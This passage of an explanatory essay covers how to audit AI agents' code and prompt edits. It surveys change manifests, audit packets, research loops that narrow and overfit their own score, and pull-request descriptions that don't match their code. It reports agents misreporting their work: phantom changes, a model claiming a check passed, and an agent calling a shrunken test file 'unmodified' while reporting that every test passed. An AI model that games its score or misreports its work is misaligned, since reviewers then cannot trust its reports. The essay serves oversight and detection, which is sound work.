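The agent was about five times better than chance at predicting fixes, but only about twice as good as chance at predicting regressions. Over nine rounds it issued 43 regression warnings, of which five were correct, and another 40 tasks regressed without a warning. An auditor who used the manifests to decide which tasks to recheck would have rechecked about five tasks a round and found five of the 45 regressions.

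The gap probably exists in part because the agent designs an edit around tasks that have just failed, with a report on each, and has much less information about which future edits would break the tasks that pass.

Some of the 45 regressions may not have been caused by an edit. If the coding agent solves a task half the time, it will fail both attempts in a quarter of rounds regardless of the edits. This noise would limit how well any manifest could predict regressions, but it also affects the predictions of fixes, which were much better.

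A loop can also measure regressions instead of relying on the agent to predict them. Self-Harness, one of the systems that Shah and Kathrotia describe, accepts an edit only if it improves results on the training tasks and breaks nothing on a separate set. HarnessBank, another system they describe, also checks that the new code actually runs, which filters out edits that look useful but never take effect. Both systems test an edit before accepting it, whereas AHE runs it for a full round before deciding whether to keep it.

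### Why a record of reasons is not a record of effects

A manifest entry is written before anyone knows what the edit will do. It can accurately record a real failure that the change addressed and still omit the edit's most important effects.

One early AHE edit added 68 lines of general rules to the system prompt, such as checking results the way the task's own tests would. The editing agent predicted that this would fix 14 tasks. A task about recovering a damaged database wasn't among them, but it went from passing one of two attempts to passing both, and it passed every time after that. Lin and colleagues compared transcripts and traced the improvement to four of the new rules. An auditor searching the manifest for that task would not have found the edit.

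The manifest also can't separate the effects of edits made in the same round. One round added both the guard against deleting results and a new prompt rule on the same subject, and both entries listed the same four tasks. When three of those tasks recovered, the two predictions looked equally accurate. To learn which edit was responsible, somebody would have to run the tasks with one edit and without the other.

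Lin and colleagues tested each type of component separately by adding it from the finished harness to the starting harness, which scored 69.7%. Adding only long-term memory raised the score to 75.3%, only the tools to 73.0%, and only the middleware to 71.9%. Adding only the system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the hardest tasks, the starting harness with only memory added scored 63.3% and the complete harness 53.3%, apparently because several components made the agent repeat the same checks until it ran out of turns.

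No individual entry would have revealed this, because each edit had a sensible reason and the harm came from the combination. The result for the system prompt shows how little readers can learn about the finished system from a list of good reasons. It doesn't prove that the 68 lines were a mistake, since some of the rules may only work alongside the tools added later.

The separate files were still useful because they made the experiment easy to run. If the editing agent had put its prompt rules, tool code and memory in one large script, Lin and colleagues would have found it harder to replace one part without affecting the others.

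Within each file, however, AHE's agent edits directly. It can write any prose in the prompt and any code in a tool, and the shell tool eventually grew to 1,364 lines. The structure consists of the division into files, the limit on where the agent may write, and the form it fills in afterwards. The system enforces the write limit by making the grading program, past results and model settings read-only. The instructions also forbid solutions written for one particular task, but an auditor would have to read the diffs to check whether the agent obeyed.

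Lin and colleagues call AHE a research prototype without a complete set of safeguards, and they haven't tested it with people in the loop. So there is no evidence yet that shows whether the manifests would help an engineer find a bad edit faster than the Git history alone would.

### Recording what each edit fixed and broke

*SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that puts more weight on the effects of edits. The system improves a prompt through many small edits. It treats the prompt as a numbered list of steps with rules under each one, and scores every version on a fixed set of training examples.

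For each edit, one call to a large model picks a target, such as step 3, and explains what is going wrong there. A second call writes out the whole prompt again with the correction. A program then compares the old and new versions and labels the differences using eight types of operation, including AddRule, DropRule and RewriteStep. If the new prompt passes a quick check on three examples, the system tests it on the remaining examples and records which ones it newly solved and which it newly got wrong.

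Here is one such record, or audit packet, in shortened form. The task was to sort a list of words alphabetically.

```
target:         step 3, the format of the answer
previous edit:  added counting and sorting rules to step 2
                15 examples fixed, 4 broken
newly broken:   #13 sorted correctly, but with commas between the words
                #16 sorted correctly, but with a word on a new line
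operations:     RewriteStep, AddRule
new rule:       put the words on one line, separated by single spaces
effect:         17 examples fixed, 6 broken; score rose from 20 to 31; kept
```

AHE's manifest lacks the last line. The two versions differ by only one edit, and the model that runs the prompt has its randomness set to zero, so a reader can attribute the 17 fixes and six failures to this edit with some confidence, but can't tell which of its two operations caused which changes. The figures come from the 50 training examples, so they don't show how the edit would do on other lists.

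Later in the same run, the system made an edit that most reviewers would probably have approved. The model had been sorting words correctly in its reasoning but copying them out in the wrong order, so the system added a rule requiring it to compare its answer with the original list before finishing. The score rose from 31 to 32. Reading the edit would not have revealed any problem, but the packet for the next edit included two examples that the rule had broken. In one, the model repeated the word "anaheim" hundreds of times. In the other, it gave a wrongly sorted list and stated that the check had passed. The system then replaced the rule with an instruction not to check the work after sorting.

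The labels are more reliable than a model's own description of its edits because a program works them out from the text. But they describe the form of a change and can miss its meaning. The program counts a rule as refined rather than replaced if the old and new wording are similar enough, with a threshold of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Re-read the list after sorting" and "do not re-read the list after sorting" score about 0.9, so the log would show this reversal as a refinement.

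The labels also do not limit what the edit can change. The second model call returns a complete prompt and is restricted only by an instruction to leave other steps alone, so these are direct edits that a program classifies afterwards, much as RAID did for refactorings.

Across 14 tasks, Ma and colleagues counted the operations in about 338 edits:

| Operation | Times used | Share of edits that included it |
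|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | 423 | 75.4% |
| Drop a rule | 147 | 31.7% |
| Refine a rule | 126 | 37.2% |
| Merge two rules | 3 | 0.6% |
| Rewrite a step's heading text | 34 | 7.3% |
| Split a step | 18 | 4.0% |
| Add a step | 14 | 3.0% |
| Rewrite the whole outline | 1 | 0.3% |

That is 766 operations, or about 2.3 per edit. An auditor could use such a log to go straight to the 34 rewritten steps, or to the one edit that replaced the whole outline. Ma and colleagues take the dropped and refined rules as a sign that the system prunes its prompts as well as adding to them. This is a fair reading, though the system added nearly three rules for every one it dropped.

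In these experiments, another model call used the log, not a person. Removing parts of the log lowered accuracy on five tasks, from 61.1% to 59.3% without the summary of the previous edit, and to 58.2% without the lists of fixed and broken examples as well. The experiments did not test whether a person could use the packets to find a bad edit.

For a human reader, SEPO's most helpful result may be that its finished prompts are short. They averaged 236 tokens, compared with 1,324 for GEPA, the strongest competing method, and scored slightly higher with both of the small models tested. Someone who only needs to know what the prompt now contains can read it in about a minute and ignore the log.

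### Loops that keep a diff and a score

Automated research loops usually keep a much plainer record. The best-known example is autoresearch, a short program that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent edits one file, `train.py`, which trains a small language model. The program runs the new version for five minutes and keeps the edit if the score improves. Otherwise it discards the edit and the agent tries something else. The agent may write anything in the file.

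Autoresearch does surprisingly well against more complex agents. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, using the same model and code editor for all of them. Autoresearch had an average improvement of 0.192 on the benchmark's scale, almost the same as the 0.193 of the best agent, which explores many branches and keeps a journal.

At first sight such a loop is also easy to audit. Every accepted change is a short diff to one file, with a number that shows what it achieved. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, ran loops of this kind for hundreds of rounds on four tasks, mostly with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the edits. These are some of the changes that one loop accepted late in a run, in shortened form:

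```
round 257:  warmup_iters      200  -> 240
round 263:  second beta       0.97 -> 0.96
round 271:  lr_decay_iters    900  -> 950
round 283:  weight_decay      0.10 -> 0.08
round 289:  warmup_iters      240  -> 220
```

Anyone who trains models can read these lines, and none looks wrong on its own. Together they show that the loop had stopped trying new kinds of changes. All five adjust the optimiser or its schedule, and the last one undoes half of the first. Early in the same run, the loop had also tried a different kind of normalisation layer, longer input texts and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

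He et al. measured the narrowing in several ways. When they compared the text of the 20 most recent accepted diffs, variety stayed almost flat because the agent kept changing different lines. They also grouped one-sentence descriptions of the edits by meaning, and the number of active groups fell by 50–70% over 500 rounds.

They also sorted the edits into nine categories by mechanism, such as optimiser, architecture, data and regularisation. To measure how evenly the edits were spread, they used entropy:

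*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of recent edits in category *i*. When the loop was fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, *H* fell from 1.76 at round 30 to 1.18 at round 300, equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common categories to 3.3 (*e*ᴴ). In the pretraining task, 74% of accepted edits by round 200 changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser settings.

The scores next to the diffs were misleading too. By round 300, the improvement measured inside the loop was 2.0 to 2.6 times the improvement on separate tests that the proposing model never saw. In pretraining, for example, the loss fell by 0.142 inside the loop but by 0.058 on other text. The separate tests seem fair. When the researchers applied 12 edits already known to be good, 93% of the gain carried over to these tests, compared with 11% for eight edits designed to exploit the loop's own score.

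He and colleagues suggest that three tendencies reinforce each other. Models often propose learning-rate changes, presumably because such changes are common in their training data. Small adjustments also pass the acceptance threshold more reliably than large ones. The agent sees its past successes, so it proposes similar changes.

### Which labels would have revealed the narrowing?

The edit format made little difference. He et al. repeated one task with Aider, which submits edits as search-and-replace blocks. The text of the edits was more varied than before, but entropy ended at 1.22 instead of 1.18, and about half the gain still did not carry over.

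Labelling the edits by syntax-tree operation probably wouldn't have helped either. All five late edits above would be logged as updates to a number, but so would three of the four varied early edits that the researchers print, which change the input length, the dropout rate and an optimiser setting. Even with an accurate and complete log of these operations, a reader couldn't tell a loop that is exploring from one that is stuck. SEPO's labels have the same weakness, because a reader can't tell from AddRule whether the new rule contains a new idea.

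The useful labels described the purpose of each edit, and the researchers could add them to ordinary diffs afterwards. A simple program assigned most of them by looking for keywords in the descriptions. Three people labelled 300 edits by hand and found nearly the same fall in entropy, from 1.72 to 1.21. A separate program, using the code's syntax tree and no descriptions from a model, found that 71% of the late pretraining edits touched the optimiser or learning-rate code, close to the 74% above. An auditor therefore doesn't need the loop to make structured edits, but does need somebody to choose categories that fit the work. These nine categories were designed for machine learning and would be little use for a payment system, for example.

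He and colleagues also used the categories while the loop was running. Their method, DAPS, favours proposals from categories that have been rare lately and rejects proposals too similar to recent ones. Every ten rounds it checks the result on a separate test. If the gain inside the loop exceeds the gain on that test by too much, DAPS returns to the last version that passed. It did so about 2.7 times per 300-round run.

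| Method | Share of the gain that carried over to unseen tests | Fall in the number of groups of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 41% | 68% |
| Separate test and reversal only | 62% | 55% |
| Variety measures only | 67% | 28% |
| DAPS, with both | 74% | 21% |

The gain inside the loop was almost as large with DAPS as without it. The third row is the most relevant to logging because it shows that a record of the kinds of edits the loop has made can improve its next edits, even without an outside test.

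Narrowing isn't always a bad sign. Across their six agents, Zou and colleagues found no significant link between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final result on held-out tests. Agents did better when they improved early and when their search moved in a few consistent directions. Zou and colleagues compared whole programs over 100 steps, whereas He and colleagues followed the purpose of each edit for 300 rounds or more. In He and colleagues' longest run, of 1,000 rounds, the problem grew worse. A loop that keeps adjusting the learning rate may have found what matters, or it may be fitting its own score. An auditor who notices this pattern can't tell which from the log, and should test the result on data that the loop has never used.

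## When does a valid, clearly labelled edit mislead its reviewer?

The late edits in He and colleagues' research loops were valid and correctly recorded, but a reader approving them one by one would have missed that most of the measured gain didn't carry over to other tests. An edit has a form, which includes its operation, syntax and label, and an effect, which is what the system does differently afterwards. Structured edits constrain the form, but a well-formed edit can still have a harmful effect, as when an over-general rule breaks working code or a change causes regressions that AHE's manifests didn't predict. Reviewers can also go wrong when a label is false, a small change causes a much larger failure elsewhere, or a restricted form has a field that accepts any code.

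### Descriptions that don't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents. They gave each description a similarity score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 0.3 *s*ₛ + 0.4 *s*_f + 0.3 *s*ₜ

The first term measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The second measures whether the pull request changes the types of file that the description mentions, such as tests. The third measures whether the wording fits the type of task. The researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand and used them to set a threshold of 0.61, below which a description counted as a mismatch.

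By that definition, 406 descriptions (1.7%) didn't match their code, but the score is crude. In the hand-labelled sample, 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches, and it flagged only 55% of the real mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, there would be about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%. The score also can't detect a false statement about how the code behaves, because it doesn't measure behaviour.

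| Outcome | Description matched | Description didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, all five agents | 80.0% | 28.3% |
| Merged, GitHub Copilot | 59.4% | 3.4% |
| Merged, the other four agents | 82% | 62% |
| Average time to merge | 16.0 hours | 55.8 hours |

The third row, calculated from the study's counts, shows how much of the gap in acceptance comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched descriptions. Most of Copilot's mismatches were "phantom changes", where the description claims work that isn't in the diff. Some of these were probably pull requests that Copilot opened and never finished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) also counts pull requests with no commits as agent failures. An empty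 pull request wastes a reviewer's time but is unlikely to mislead anyone. Among the other four agents, the difference in acceptance was statistically significant only for OpenAI Codex.

The gap in merge time may depend on a few slow cases. The study's breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 mismatched pull requests that were merged, and those 112 averaged about 34 hours. For the overall average to reach 55.8 hours, the other three would need to average about five weeks. Both gaps remained significant after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the study can't show that the descriptions caused them.

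Descriptions that omit changes are more likely to mislead than empty pull requests. Of 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions that researchers sorted by hand, 45.4% claimed changes that weren't there, 22.0% omitted significant changes and 18.8% were placeholder text. For refactorings, omission was the most common problem, at 40.5%.

People also write poor descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, and found that the agents' descriptions resembled their diffs slightly more closely, averaging 0.83 against 0.78 on one measure. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents described single commits better than people did but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse. These measures compare the general meaning of two texts. "Removes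 the null check" and "keeps the null check" would probably get similar scores, so the scores are better evidence of whether a description is on topic than of whether it is true.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked individual claims in 435 reports that agents gave to users against records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37.2%), the records contradicted or failed to support at least one claim. This figure isn't comparable with the 1.7%, because it covers reports made during a conversation and includes errors as small as a wrong count.

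One case resembles a typed configuration change. An agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page and search again to see all the serious findings. But the page's requests still set the limit to 100, which overrode the new default. A reviewer would have seen one accurately labelled change to a number and might not have guessed that the user would see no difference.

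Category labels can mislead too. Many projects start each commit message with a type, such as "feat" (feature), "fix" or "docs". In *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied these types in plugins for Claude Code, which consist largely of text instructions for the model. Of 8,007 commits classed as "docs", only 16% changed documentation for people. About 80% were features or fixes, because editing the instructions changes what the agent does. These percentages are approximate, because the study's own classifier assigned some of the original types and a model re-sorted the commits. A reviewer who skims documentation changes could easily skim a change to the agent's behaviour.

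### Checking a label against what changed

A program can check some labels against the actual changes. It can compare the list of files an agent says it changed with the list in Git. A refactoring detector like the one in RefactoringMirror can look for other kinds of edits in a change labelled as a refactoring. Such checks would be useful, because maintainers merged 73.5% of the 438 refactoring pull requests by agents in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), including some that introduced new security issues.

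A reviewer who compares a file with the wrong version can miss earlier changes. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.1 took over a job from another model and inherited a test file that had already shrunk from 15 checks to four. Claude's final note described the file as "unmodified" and reported that every test passed. That note was consistent with the version Claude inherited, but a comparison with the version from the start of the job would have revealed the missing checks.

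*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a check that compares the changes an agent declares with the changes in its folder. The check found undeclared changes, but people had requested several of them partway through, and the workflow had no way to add those requests to the plan. It also raised false alarms when other programs wrote to the folder, because it used file sizes and modification times to detect changes. The paper suggests comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, but does not test this.

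Claims about behaviour are harder to check. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and of the claims it flagged, 91% were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when simply prompted to look for them. But an agent's records can't show what the code would do in conditions nobody tried.

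Somebody has to run the code to check a claim about its performance. In *Below the Stopwatch*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) tested 82 pull requests in which agents claimed to make Python programs faster or lighter. Another agent, which hadn't seen the claim, wrote a program to exercise the changed code in each pull request, and the researchers timed the old and new versions. The new version was faster in 32 cases, slower in 22 and not clearly different in 28. The output also changed in 42 cases, sometimes because of new defaults or error messages.

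They also checked the stated reason for each improvement. For example, a program that now reads a file once instead of many times should make fewer requests to the operating system. The expected sign appeared in 28 of the 32 faster cases, though often only as a lower count of processor instructions, which falls with almost any speed-up. In one of the other four, Copilot claimed to load items on demand instead of all at once. The new version made 3.5 times as many requests to the operating system but took 12% less time, so a reviewer who measured only running time would have accepted the explanation.

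Maintainers seem to approve many improvements that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 30 performance fixes by agents that maintainers had already merged. Eighteen delivered what they claimed, three fell short, and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small, and the test programs may not resemble real use.

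### Small changes that caused large outages

A label can describe a change correctly without showing how it will affect other parts of a system. Two large outages in 2025 began with small changes to configuration or data. Language models didn't make either change, but a model could submit a similar one through a structured form.

In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, traces its outage of 18 November through these steps:

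1. Engineers changed a database's permissions so that users could see the details of certain underlying tables. The users already had access to the tables themselves.
2. A query that listed the columns of one table didn't specify which database to search. It now found the underlying copies too and returned duplicates.
3. Another program used the results to build a file for the system that judges whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic but now listed more than 200.
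4. The software that routes web traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The newer version of it crashed when it received the larger file.

The query, slightly shortened, was:

```
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
```

The query had worked until the permissions changed. Someone reviewing the new permissions would have seen nothing about bots or web traffic, and the query wasn't in the diff. The first customer errors appeared 23 minutes after the change, and most traffic recovered about three hours later, once engineers had restored an older copy of the file.

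Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began with a policy that contained blank fields, according to Google's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025). Engineers had earlier added new code to Service Control, the system that checks customers' quotas. They released it one region at a time, but it ran only when a policy used it, and none did until the faulty policy arrived. The database copied that policy around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

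A stricter form might have rejected a policy with those fields blank and prevented Google's outage. Cloudflare's problem was harder to catch that way because the permission change itself was valid. A check would have had to examine the file produced several steps later. Cloudflare said afterwards that it would check its own configuration files as carefully as files from users.

Choosing which changes need extra checks is also difficult. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) recommends targeted checks of permissions and destructive changes when agents create, extend, migrate or remove infrastructure. But a reviewer checking Cloudflare's permissions change for excessive access would have found none.

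### Releasing the whole change in stages

Gradual rollouts like Spotify's are the usual protection against unexpected effects. Both companies already used one, but only for part of the change. Google rolled out the new code gradually, but not the data that activated it. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google concluded that a feature flag would have caught the problem in staging. A feature flag is a switch that lets engineers turn on new code gradually, starting with internal projects.

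Cloudflare updated its database gradually, but sent a file built from it to the entire network every few minutes. The file was bad if the query that built it ran on an updated part of the database, and good otherwise. Because only the database update was gradual, the network repeatedly failed and recovered, which led engineers to suspect an attack and made the cause harder to find.

Staging can also fail when a fault appears only under unusual conditions. Microsoft's email service and other products failed on 12 November 2026 because of a defect in a change that had begun rolling out in July. The change had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to Spiker (2026) in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect took effect when planned maintenance had reduced capacity,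 Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers should have been able to handle all three at once.

It isn't clear how often the current rush to fix security flaws, many of them found by AI, causes outages. Bank executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly told Congress that a run of outages that month was related to such fixes. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, listed nine outages from the same week and found explicit reports of patching for only one, which was at the NSA.

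### Fields that accept any code

Some structured forms have a field whose contents are unrestricted. Claude Code plugins, for example, can include a configuration file called `hooks.json`. Each entry, or hook, specifies an event and a shell command that runs automatically when the event occurs. In simplified notation, this hook checks the code after every edit:

```
event:    PostToolUse (after Claude edits a file)
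command:  npm run lint
```

A program can easily confirm that the event exists and that the command is a piece of text. But this hook would pass the same check:

```
event:    PostToolUse (after Claude edits a file)
command:  sh scripts/after-edit.sh
```

"Run a check after each edit" could be an honest label for either hook. To judge the second, a reviewer has to open the script, which can be any length and can call other programs. Someone could also change the script later without touching `hooks.json`. A reviewer can't fully judge the first hook from its command either, because `npm run lint` runs whatever the project has defined as "lint" in another file.

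Faults in this part of a plugin are common. Of 83 fixes that Hereiz and colleagues examined by hand, 27 (32.5%) repaired plugin scripts or `hooks.json`. This shows that the unrestricted part needs proper review, though not how many of those faults a reviewer had missed.

Other forms of structured edit leave similar room for large changes. CodeStruct's replace operation has a field for the complete new function, and Spotify's Fleetshift accepts any program that fits in a Docker image. Even Davineni's field change, which looks much more restrictive, can set a software version. That can replace the entire program a service runs, while the reviewer sees only a one-line diff. To judge the change properly, the reviewer might have to read everything that differs between the two versions.

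If a field holds a command to run, a team can allow only commands from an approved list, although it then has to extend the list for each new need. The team can also treat any change to the field, or to a script named there, as an ordinary code change. Storing the script's hash beside the command would let the software refuse to run a script that has changed since its review, but somebody still has to read the script the first time.

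### Testing and proving the effect

When reviewers have to read code again, they can use the same checks as for a direct edit. A machine-checked proof can cover every input within stated limits, whereas tests cover only chosen inputs. A small program, the proof checker, verifies each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. The reviewer can then concentrate on the statement the model proved, which may be much shorter than the code or the proof.

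Such proofs used to take experts years, but models now write them for ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but these programs could still give wrong answers.

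A proof, like a test, covers only the properties someone thought to check. Trying to prove that Cloudflare's software couldn't crash, whatever file it received, would have exposed the fault in the newer version before the outage. But Cloudflare was also running an older version that would have passed this check. Instead of crashing, it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked many real people.
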